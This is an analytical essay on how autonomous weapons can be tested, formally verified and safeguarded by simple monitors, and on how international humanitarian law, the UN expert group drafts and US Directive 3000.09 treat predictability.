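A fairer comparison would need a record of every activation, including the many in which nothing went wrong. Some of that information already exists. Aegis ships record what their sensors detect and what their operators do, and investigators used these recordings to reconstruct the last minutes of Flight 655 second by second. The public usually learns what such recordings contain only after an accident.

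## Can a complex weapon be made predictable without testing every case?

People can make a complex weapon more predictable by narrowing the conditions in which they use it, testing its parts separately, proving some of its properties mathematically, or adding a simple monitor that overrides the complex software. None of these methods requires testing every case, but each leaves some possible failures unaddressed.

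### Limits on use

Before launch, a user can restrict what type of target a weapon attacks, in what area, for how long and how many times. Kayser and Pletsch report that some existing weapons require the user to set these limits for every mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes. Setting the limits each time takes longer, but it makes the user think about the specific mission. The limits also help testers, and several governments want to make them a legal requirement.

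Haug and colleagues illustrate their contingency formula with a system with five sensors and five environmental factors, each with five levels. Suppose the factors are light, weather, terrain, season and amount of civilian traffic. A commander who allows the weapon to operate only in clear daylight over open sea has fixed the first three.

| Restriction | Contingencies | Time needed at one test a second |
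|---|---|---|
| None | 5⁵ × 5⁵ = 9,765,625 | 113 days |
| Two levels allowed for each environmental factor | 5⁵ × 2⁵ = 100,000 | 28 hours |
| Three environmental factors fixed | 5⁵ × 5² = 78,125 | 22 hours |
| All five environmental factors fixed | 5⁵ = 3,125 | 52 minutes |

Fixing one factor divides the number of combinations by five, so a few restrictions save more work than any faster simulator could. But even the strictest limits on the surroundings leave 3,125 combinations of sensor readings. If one of the sensors is a camera, a single row in the table, such as "clear daylight over open sea", also covers an enormous variety of pictures.

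Engineers can enforce limits on area, duration and number of strikes with short written rules that compare a position, a clock or a counter with a set value. These rules are easy to check, although a jammer that falsifies satellite signals can give a drone the wrong position. A limit on target type is much weaker because it depends on the drone's classifier. If a drone is restricted to attacking tanks, the limit fails when the classifier misidentifies something else as a tank.

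Suppose a permitted area contains two enemy tanks and 500 civilian vehicles. The drone recognises a tank 90% of the time and mistakes a civilian vehicle for one once in 1,000 encounters. If it meets every vehicle once, it will on average attack 1.8 tanks and 0.5 civilian vehicles. If the user allows only one strike and the drone meets the vehicles in random order, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 16%. The limit reduces expected civilian harm by about two-thirds without improving the classifier.

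Choosing an area with fewer civilians would help more. With 50 civilian vehicles instead of 500, the chance of a wrongful first strike falls to about 2%. A short mission leaves less time for civilian vehicles to return. The military disadvantage is that an enemy who works out the limits can stay outside them, for example by moving only at night.

### Testing the parts separately

Modular design reduces the number of tests by limiting how many readings a weapon combines at once. The drone in the earlier example combined ten features with four levels each, which made 1,048,576 sets of readings. Suppose its engineers divide the features evenly between two modules, and each module passes on one of four possible results. Testers then have to check 4⁵ = 1,024 sets of readings for each module and 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of results, or 2,064 cases in all.

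Testing modules separately greatly reduces the number of tests needed, but it is reliable only if the modules affect each other solely through the results they pass on. In practice they may share a camera, a processor and a battery, so a module that works well alone may respond too late when another is using the processor. Engineers may also misunderstand what one module needs from another. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while the navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds. Each program could have passed all of its own team's tests despite this mismatch.

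Learned components make such mismatches harder to spot. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, describe two experiments with stop signs that researchers had altered to look worn. In one, a classifier mistook every altered sign for a speed limit. In the other, a detector first had to find the sign in the scene, and the system recognised every one. They attribute the difference largely to the first team cropping the signs perfectly by hand, which no detector would do. Testing the classifier alone therefore made the whole system look worse than it was. It could also make a system look better than it is, if the testers supplied neat, centred pictures but the drone's detector cut off half the vehicle.

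Engineers can specify what input each module needs and what output it must then produce. A classifier's specification might require the whole vehicle to be in the picture and at least 40 pixels wide. Testers can then concentrate on whether the detector supplies pictures that meet this requirement, and the drone can discard any that don't. Testers still have to check the complete weapon for effects that the specifications don't cover.

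*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that the same difficulty arises in swarms, even when every member has its own safety mechanism. Two drones that each swerve correctly around a fixed obstacle may swerve into each other.

### Mathematical proof

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without anyone trying them. Consider a tiny network that takes a number x between 0 and 2 and computes

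y = 2 × max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The function max(0, x), known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many neural networks consist largely of such units. Suppose an engineer wants to show that y never exceeds 3. Trying a million values of x would not settle the matter, but two cases do:

- If x is at most 1, the second term is zero, so y = 2x, which is at most 2.
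- If x is more than 1, then y = 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, which is at most 3.

#### The ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system's designers originally stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five small neural networks could replace the table using less than three megabytes.

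Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An earlier certification effort had run 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, whose inputs vary continuously, so any set of tests leaves some distances and angles untried.

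Every network has 300 ReLUs, each of which can be in either of two states, so a proof by cases like the one above might need 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. The team's program, Reluplex, avoids most of them. It searches for an input that would violate the property. It starts with trial values that may break some of the network's rules, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when it has repaired the same ReLU several times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of all the others. If the search finds a consistent set of values, the engineers have a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds for the entire range of inputs.

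The team proved that 42 networks would never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Other properties were harder to prove. One took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the remaining four.

Reluplex also checked that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and found counterexamples in 35 networks. The team later accepted this behaviour because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice. A different counterexample exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. People must therefore decide whether a counterexample shows a fault in the network or in the property they chose to check.

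#### What current tools can prove

Programs for verifying neural networks now compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The original ACAS Xu problems, some of which once took days or never finished, now have a time limit of 116 seconds each. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

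The 94% applies to problems that submitters choose to fit the time limits, and some submitters also filter out problems that are too easy. A tool might therefore prove a different share of what a weapons developer wants to know. For image classifiers, the usual property to prove is that the answer stays the same if every pixel in a particular picture changes slightly.

| Largest change to any pixel | Pictures classified correctly | Pictures also proved safe from such changes |
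|---|---|---|
| 2/255 of the brightness range (under 1%) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 of the brightness range (about 3%) | 57.2% | 35.5% |

These results are for two networks that sort tiny pictures into ten everyday classes. Their developers trained them specifically to make such proofs possible, and the network that resists larger changes is much less accurate on ordinary pictures. An army that chose a classifier because it was easier to verify could therefore get one that is worse at recognising tanks.

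Another set of problems in the competition involves a moving camera, as a drone would have. The proofs cover movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a drone flying at 20 metres a second and taking 30 pictures a second moves about 67 centimetres between pictures, some 67,000 times as far.

Verification tools can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property that holds in exact arithmetic may fail by a tiny margin on the actual chip. Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that Reluplex was free of this problem. The competition's organisers want each tool eventually to produce a proof that other software can check, so users would no longer have to trust the tool itself.

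#### No formula for a civilian

A proof covers only the property that engineers specify. For ACAS Xu, they could specify it as ranges of distance, angle and speed. To prove that a drone never strikes a civilian, engineers would first have to define which grids of pixels show a civilian. Nobody has such a definition, and an engineer who had one could use it in the drone instead of a trained classifier.

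Some of the relevant facts are not in the picture. Kayser and Pletsch point out that the same person can be protected or a lawful target, depending on the context and the person's actions. Two identical pictures of a man beside a lorry may therefore require different answers.

Researchers have found a way to partly avoid needing a formula that defines a car in pixels. One problem set in the 2026 competition joins two networks. The first generates an image of a road from a stated distance to the car ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and the second estimates the distance from the image. Engineers can then prove that the estimate is close enough to the stated distance. But the proof covers only images that the first network can generate, so it does not cover a car under camouflage netting if the network cannot generate one.

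Proof is best suited to rules about quantities the weapon can measure. Engineers may be able to prove that the software never releases a munition outside the permitted area, after the deadline or once it has used up its allowed strikes. That would make the limits on use more dependable, but it would not improve the reliability of the weapon's choice of target within those limits.

### A simple monitor that can take over

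When engineers cannot verify a complex controller, they sometimes put a simpler one beside it. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller can do much less but keeps the system out of danger, and a monitor switches control between the two.

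Researchers originally devised the arrangement to try out new controllers on equipment they could not risk losing. The safe controller can be simple enough to verify because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it does not need to be able to complete the mission.

#### When to switch

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. It is flying straight towards the boundary at speed v, the monitor checks it every Δ seconds, and it can accelerate at up to a and brake at b. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The monitor should therefore hand over control if the distance to the boundary is no more than

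vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the drone might cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. With a check every tenth of a second and both a and b equal to 5 metres per second squared, the drone has to start braking 44 metres from the boundary at 20 metres a second, and 168 metres from it at 40 metres a second.

The monitor's calculation does not depend on why the complex controller is flying the drone towards the boundary, so it is the same even if that controller is a neural network with a billion weights. A major advantage of this method is that engineers have to verify only the monitor, the safe controller and the measurements these two use. They have to add a margin to the calculation if wind can push the drone forward or if its position is uncertain by ten metres.

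If the margin is too large, the safe controller interrupts flights that would have ended safely, which makes the weapon less useful. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a variant called Neural Simplex reduces these interruptions by passing limited information from the safe controller to the complex one.

#### A monitor in flight

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014, after years of flight tests. The monitor, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency climb, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a trainee who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the Air Force credits it with saving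 at least ten pilots.

The complex controller in this case is a human, whose behavior nobody can verify either. The rescues are good evidence that a simple rule can safely override an unpredictable controller at high speed, but they do not show how often the system fails. The system also cannot avoid a mast that is missing from its map.

#### Why target selection is different

Aircraft designers can describe most dangerous states in terms of height, speed and distance, all of which the aircraft measures. They also know at least one action that usually leads to safety, such as climbing.

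The obvious fallback for a weapon that selects targets is to hold fire. This is simple and safe for bystanders, but not always safe for the people the weapon protects. A drone hunting tanks may only miss an opportunity by holding fire, but when a ship's gun doesn't fire at an incoming missile, the result can be fatal, as it was when the crew of USS *Stark* left their Phalanx on standby.

Specifying when the monitor should intervene is even harder. A monitor meant to stop every strike on a civilian has to recognise civilians, the task that made the original classifier impossible to verify. A second classifier may catch some of the first one's mistakes, but a monitor that relies on it is no longer simple and verified.

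Galliott and Scholz propose a more modest system, a "suppressor" that would abort a strike if the weapon unexpectedly detected a protected symbol such as the Red Cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender. People would still choose the target in the normal way. They contrast this with Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a prototype designed to determine whether an attack is permissible under the laws of war, which requires far more complicated reasoning.

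The suppressor can only prevent strikes, so if it misses an emblem, the weapon is no more dangerous than it would be without a suppressor. Suppose a weapon would attack one marked ambulance in 100 without the suppressor, and the suppressor misses one emblem in ten. If the errors are independent, the suppressor cuts that rate to one in 1,000. But if the errors share a cause, such as mud that hides both the emblem and the shape of the vehicle, the rate may stay at one in 100.

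Galliott and Scholz consider the objection that enemy soldiers would paint red crosses on their tanks. They reply that this is already illegal, and that armed forces could check suspicious markings with the Red Cross. Expecting such checks in the middle of a battle seems too optimistic, though wasting a few missiles may be acceptable. A bigger limitation is that most civilians carry no emblem. The suppressor might save an ambulance or a hospital whose coordinates are on a list, but it would not protect a family in an unmarked car.

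### Testing Aegis with firing disabled

An even simpler override is a switch that physically disconnects the firing circuit. Warship crews use such a switch to test the Aegis combat system where they will operate it.

According to Scharre, whom Haug and colleagues quote, when a ship arrives in a new theatre, the crew first checks its "doctrine", the preset rules for how Aegis responds to what it detects, to find out whether anything in the area might cause it to fire in peacetime. The crew switches on a hardware cut-out called the Fire Inhibit System, then lets Aegis respond to the real aircraft and ships around it. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Aegis training centre, said that with the cut-out on, "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick".

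This covers conditions that a list of environmental factors would miss, because the real local airliners, fishing boats and odd radar reflections are there and testers do not have to imagine them. If a rule would make the ship fire at the morning flight to Dubai, the crew can find out without harming anyone and change the rule.

Such a test covers only what happens while it is running, so Haug and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it eliminates the exponential growth in environmental contingencies that designers must plan for. If 300 civilian aircraft pass and Aegis would not have fired at any of them, the zero-failure formula puts the error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This assumes that the flights are independent, which airliners following the same route every day hardly are. The test also takes place before combat begins, so it includes no damaged friendly jets returning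 with their transponders off and no enemy trying to deceive the crew.

An army could test a drone in a similar way by removing the warhead, flying it over the intended area and recording what it would have attacked. People could then check the recordings for buses. The drone would have to survive the flight, and the results would soon be out of date if civilians moved or the weather changed. A week of these flights would probably still reveal more about the mistakes the drone would make there than another million runs of a simulator built from pictures of other places.

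### Putting AI into a mine

So far, the aim has been to make complex weapons easier to predict. Designers can also make a simple weapon more complex so that it attacks fewer of the wrong targets.

Sauer (2024) uses the German PARM anti-tank mine as an example in *An Ethical Mine Field?*. The mine stands beside a road with a thin fibre-optic cable laid across the vehicle's path. It measures the light passing through the cable and fires a warhead sideways when a tank squeezes or breaks it. A car presses too lightly to set it off, but Sauer notes that a heavy civilian lorry might do so if a pebble in the tyre concentrated the pressure on one spot.

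He then imagines a PARM with AI. It would keep the cable and add a thermal camera, a microphone and a trained model that recognises, say, a Russian T-72 tank by its shape, heat and sound. It would fire only if every sensor indicated a T-72. Soldiers could switch it off by radio to let their own vehicles through and to make the minefield easier to clear after the war.

The new mine would be harder to test thoroughly. The idealised mine in the earlier example had 162 contingencies. Adding three sensors with four levels each and two environmental factors with three levels each would raise the total to 162 × 4³ × 3² = 93,312. The mine would also have the weaknesses of learned components, such as vulnerability to poisoned training data and to an enemy fooling its sensors, both of which Sauer mentions.

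But testers would not need to examine all of these contingencies to know that the new mine will not fire at any vehicle that would have been safe from the old one. If the mine still requires the same signal from the cable, the extra sensors can only stop it from firing, however bad the classifier is. Suppose the cable responds wrongly to one lorry in 1,000 and the other sensors together mistake one lorry in 100 for a tank. The mine would then fire at one lorry in 100,000 if the errors are independent, and at worst one in 1,000.

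Requiring all the sensors to agree also makes the mine miss more tanks. If each of the four responds correctly to 95% of tanks, independently of the others, all four do so only 81% of the time. An army might require any three sensors to agree instead, which would raise the figure to 98.6%. But that would remove the guarantee, because the camera, the heat sensor and the microphone could trigger the mine with no pressure on the cable. Sauer raises a similar danger when he asks whether designers should keep the cable so that an enemy cannot trick the mine into attacking a minivan.

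He also suggests that the chance of a false positive should be one in a million or one in ten million. Testing the whole mine to the first standard, at 95% confidence, would take about three million encounters without an error. Testing the cable to one in 1,000, and the other sensors together to one in 1,000, would take only about 6,000 encounters in total, and multiplying the two rates would give one in a million. The calculation is valid only if the errors are independent, and testers would need evidence of that, because a heavy tracked bulldozer might cause errors in the cable, the camera and the microphone at once.

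Designers must also choose what the mine does when it loses radio contact. If it switches itself off, an enemy can clear a path with a jammer. If it stays armed, nobody can stop it when a convoy of refugees approaches, although its sensors may still recognise that the vehicles are not tanks.

Sauer concludes that more autonomy is "straightforwardly better" in this case. He is right about the risk to civilian vehicles if the mine keeps its cable and adds further conditions for firing. The people who lay it can be more confident that it will not fire at a bus, even though they know less about how its software works. They would still have to consider things that no sensor on the mine can detect. For example, even perfect recognition of a T-72 would not show which side the tank belongs to, because Russia and Ukraine both use it.

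## How much predictability do law and military policy require?

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, has no rule that a weapon must be predictable, but commanders can follow some of its rules only if they can foresee, at least roughly, whom or what a weapon will strike. The most important of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but most international lawyers think its main rules on attacks bind every state as customary law.

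### Foresight in the rules on attack

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, such as tanks and ammunition depots. Additional Protocol I also forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that the user cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A user who cannot tell what kind of object will trigger a weapon cannot comply with these rules.

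Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attacker who has no idea how many civilians a weapon might hit cannot compare them.

Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check that their targets are military, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A soldier with a rifle can do this for each shot, but the user of an autonomous weapon must do most of it in advance, for every strike the weapon might make, and may be unable to call the weapon back. According to Anews, the ICRC has warned that these rules are harder to follow with such weapons because their effects are difficult to predict and limit.

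None of these duties comes with a permitted error rate, and a single figure would be hard to justify. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it meets. The user should expect 0.01 wrongful strikes on a desert front where it will meet ten such vehicles, and five at the edge of a city where it will meet 5,000. Sending the drone against the same enemy column might be lawful in the desert and unlawful near the city. A legal limit of 1 in 10,000 would rule out the desert attack for little benefit, while a limit of 1 in 1,000 would seem to permit the attack near the city.

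The amount of testing also affects the calculation. If testers had only been able to show that the error rate was below 1 in 100, the user near the city would have to allow for as many as 50 wrongful strikes, even if the drone were just as accurate as before.

One drawback of having no numerical standard for predictability is that two commanders can read the same test report, reach opposite conclusions about whether the same attack would be lawful, and both have a respectable legal argument.

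A wrongful engagement is not always a violation of the law. Lawyers judge an attack by the information reasonably available to the attacker at the time, so a commander who relied on sound tests and checked the area may have acted lawfully even if the drone hits a bus. A commander who ignored a known weakness, or sent the drone into surroundings where nobody had tested it, would have a much weaker defence.

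### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers generally consider the weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to imagine every possible misuse.

Reviewers can approve a weapon only with evidence of what it does. For a mine, the results of firing trials and a description of where soldiers will lay it may be enough. For a drone with a trained classifier, a good result in open country is little evidence of how it will perform in towns, so reviewers might approve it only for open country. Such an approval is reliable only to the extent that the tests match the permitted conditions.

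Each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result. Few states are known to conduct reviews regularly. Joining the Protocol does not seem to determine whether a state conducts them. Ukraine's delegate told the UN expert group in September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, according to a UN transcript. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its new weapons since the 1970s.

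Software updates raise the question of when a weapon is new enough to need another review. The group's December 2025 draft called for one when a modification has "a significant impact" on how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it called the more familiar standard in legal reviews, and the chair adopted that word in his next draft. Neither word makes clear whether retraining a classifier on 500 new pictures of tanks calls for a review. Engineers often cannot tell what such a change has done until they test the new version, so a state should not wait for proof of a material effect before testing.

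### A testable weapon that most states ban

Mines show that the law can restrict a weapon even when testers understand it very well. Two treaties do so, in different ways.

Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) allows anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. A force that lays mines that do not both self-destruct and self-deactivate must mark, fence and guard the area, and normally must clear it before leaving. Forces must also record where they lay mines, and they may not use anti-personnel mines that ordinary metal detectors cannot find. These duties are meant to provide the operational predictability that the mine's mechanism lacks.

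This protocol sets numerical limits on how many remotely delivered mines may fail to destroy or deactivate themselves. These limits apply to timers and batteries, which engineers can test. The negotiators set no limit on how often a working mine may kill a civilian, perhaps because no test of the mine could show whether it met such a limit.

The Ottawa Convention (the 1997 Mine Ban Convention) goes further and bans anti-personnel mines even if they are fenced off, have self-destruct timers or are perfectly reliable. It does not cover charges that a soldier detonates by command or mines that only a vehicle is meant to set off, although some of these mines work in much the same way as anti-personnel mines, with a higher threshold. The ban therefore depends on who is likely to set off the weapon and whether a person decides to fire it, not on technical predictability.

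The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already applied to mines before 1997. States that wanted a ban still needed a separate treaty, because others argued that careful forces could use mines lawfully. Campaigners can reasonably cite this as a reason for specific rules on autonomous weapons too. But mines had been killing civilians for decades by then, so negotiators could point to a record of harm that does not yet exist for drones that choose their own targets.

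#### Withdrawals since 2025

Five countries have since left the Ottawa Convention, the first to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they argued that the threat from Russia had grown. About 160 states remain in the convention.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the fighting ends. In July 2025 it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation, although the convention's text does not provide for suspension.

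The five states argued from military need, so they did not have to claim that mines had become safer for civilians. They are still bound by Amended Protocol II, which requires them to fence and guard long-lived anti-personnel mines. In effect, they have moved from a rule based on the assumption that nobody can adequately control who steps on such a mine to one that relies on the user to try.

The United States also never joined. In June 2022 President Biden barred American forces from using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, although in November 2024 he approved sending some to Ukraine. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had signed a memo cancelling Biden's policy, lifting the geographical limit and giving officials 90 days to write a replacement. Amended Protocol II, which the United States ratified in 1999, still binds it.

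### How "predictable" left the UN text twice

The UN expert group has spent three years trying to turn the general duties into elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 would prohibit using a system if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It adds that states should:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
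- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use;
- test and evaluate the system, including through realistic simulations of its use in operational environments.

These provisions are about operational predictability, since they concern what people can foresee and control. The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in the draft. They were removed, restored and then removed again, and in September 2026 Human Rights Watch criticised the group for removing references to predictability and reliability from its final report.

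They had been in earlier drafts. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, records that participants in an online meeting on 28 January noticed they were missing from the December text. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked for them to be restored, either in their old place or in the part on testing. They were back in the July draft, together with traceability and explainability, and the ICRC listed the paragraph containing them among those it said the group had to keep.

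| Text | References to predictability and related terms |
|---|---|
| Drafts before December 2025 | Present |
| 18 December 2025 | Absent |
| 7 July 2026 | All four terms present |
| 3 September 2026 | Predictable, reliable and traceable present, with explainability in a weaker position |
| Final report, 4 September 2026 | Absent |

UNODA (2026) gives the dates of the July and September drafts. According to a United Nations transcript, Peru was still praising the requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability on the afternoon of 3 September, while Chile regretted that explainability no longer had equal standing with them. The final deletion therefore came in the last day and a half of a three-year process. The report is dated Friday because the chair proposed to "stop the clock" that evening, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday.

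Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text, but does not say who objected to these particular words. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

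#### The argument over the words

Delegations had been raising objections for days. Some, including the United Arab Emirates, repeatedly asked what standard of predictability and reliability the text would require. France, Australia and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" added before the terms. The United Kingdom observed that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. It added that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing how an AI system reached its output, not to finding the person accountable for it. According to the United Nations record, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not consider these to be agreed terms of IHL and tried to keep them by adding explanations.

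Ukraine, which is fighting a war with large numbers of drones, gave the plainest defence of the paragraph. Its delegate said the paragraph "reflects ordinary common sense" because any responsible user or commander must want a predictable and reliable system.

A qualifier such as "adequately" would have kept the terms without making them much more precise. Nobody proposed a way to measure adequacy, so a state could have declared almost any tested weapon adequately predictable. Still, critics could have asked governments whether a weapon met the standard, and a reviewer would have had to record some answer.

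Delegations also disagreed about simulations. Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to specify that simulations be realistic, and Ukraine thought they had to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom suggested requiring simulations only "when necessary", since developers may be able to establish performance by other means. That is reasonable for a mine, because engineers can measure its response directly. A developer who skipped simulation for a complex drone would need a very large number of live trials instead.

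#### What remained

According to the chair's summary, the measures in the adopted report are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The report also contains prohibitions based on IHL and requires control and human judgement. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account quotes the December wording on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. Even without that wording, Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks using means of combat whose effects the user cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

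The deletion removed an explicit requirement for the machine and left one about what its users must understand. In practice the second implies much of the first, because nobody can understand the effects of a drone whose classifier responds erratically. But the second is harder for engineers to apply, because they can test how consistently software identifies a tank, whereas whether a commander "understands" the anticipated effects is a matter of judgement.

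Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version does not refer to design and development. Failed tests are easiest to act on during those stages.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. About 100 states had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, as an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner notes.

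Support for negotiations had already grown considerably. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

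### Ban the unpredictable, or rely on existing law?

After the conference, the ICRC again called for a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict all others. In its 2021 position, "unpredictable" covered weapons designed or used in a way that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Because this includes how a weapon is used, the same drone could be acceptable over open sea and prohibited over a town.

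One of the ICRC's proposed restrictions would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would make their effects easier to foresee without requiring better technology. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The bus's status can change within minutes, while a tank remains a military object throughout a drone's hour-long search. Harpy would probably satisfy this restriction if its software could tell military radars from civilian ones. The drone with a classifier might formally satisfy it and still hit a bus that it mistook for a tank.

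The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, even if the weapons are predictable. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations of humanitarian law, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. For example, a sentry gun that fires at every moving person is highly predictable, but it would fire at someone walking out with raised hands.

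Russia takes the opposite view. Its delegate told the review conference's preparatory committee in September 2026 that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. He added that such weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States has likewise argued that existing law is sufficient. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the September report only on the understanding that the report created no new obligations and that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own commitments.

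There is a good case for relying on existing law. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, and they already prohibit attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. New terms without an agreed meaning could lead states to argue about the terms instead of the conduct. National rules are also easier to revise than a treaty when the technology changes.

If each government decides how much predictability is enough, using secret tests and reviews, outsiders can check the decision only after something has gone wrong. Austria warned the preparatory committee that many separate national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. A paragraph in the expert group's draft encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, which the United Kingdom considered the paragraph's most valuable part because it could build states' confidence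 in each other's standards. But states can describe their review procedures without disclosing what a review found about a particular drone.

Others think the debate should not focus on predictability because, as Conroy pointed out, carefully planned strikes with limited AI have killed many civilians. The law partly accommodates this objection. An accurate prediction that a strike will kill 40 civilians does not make the strike lawful, and it makes ignorance a poor excuse for the commander. Proportionality then depends on what the commander considers excessive, and better testing cannot help with that judgment. The objection is therefore strong against a treaty that requires only predictability, but weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would also limit targets. It also gives no reason to tolerate weapons whose effects are unknown.

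### The Pentagon's directive and its test office

National policies cover testing in more detail than any treaty does. The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version applies to weapons with autonomous functions whether or not they contain AI.

The policy requires developers to verify and validate hardware and software thoroughly and to test the weapon under realistic conditions. The tests must give confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. After a software change, they repeat earlier tests to check that safety features still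 work, and they examine any new operating states separately.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some types are exempt, including operator-supervised guns that defend crewed ships against sudden attacks, such as Phalanx. The deputy head of the department can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, but it sets no maximum failure rate. This allows sensibly different standards for a gun on a ship and a drone over a city. It also means that two programmes could both comply after very different amounts of testing.

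The directive expressly excludes mines and unguided munitions. This is understandable if the aim was to control new kinds of autonomy, and the United States has a separate policy on mines. But an ordinary mine fitted with a thermal camera and a trained classifier might escape the directive's testing requirements if officials still call it a mine, even though those additions make the testing useful.

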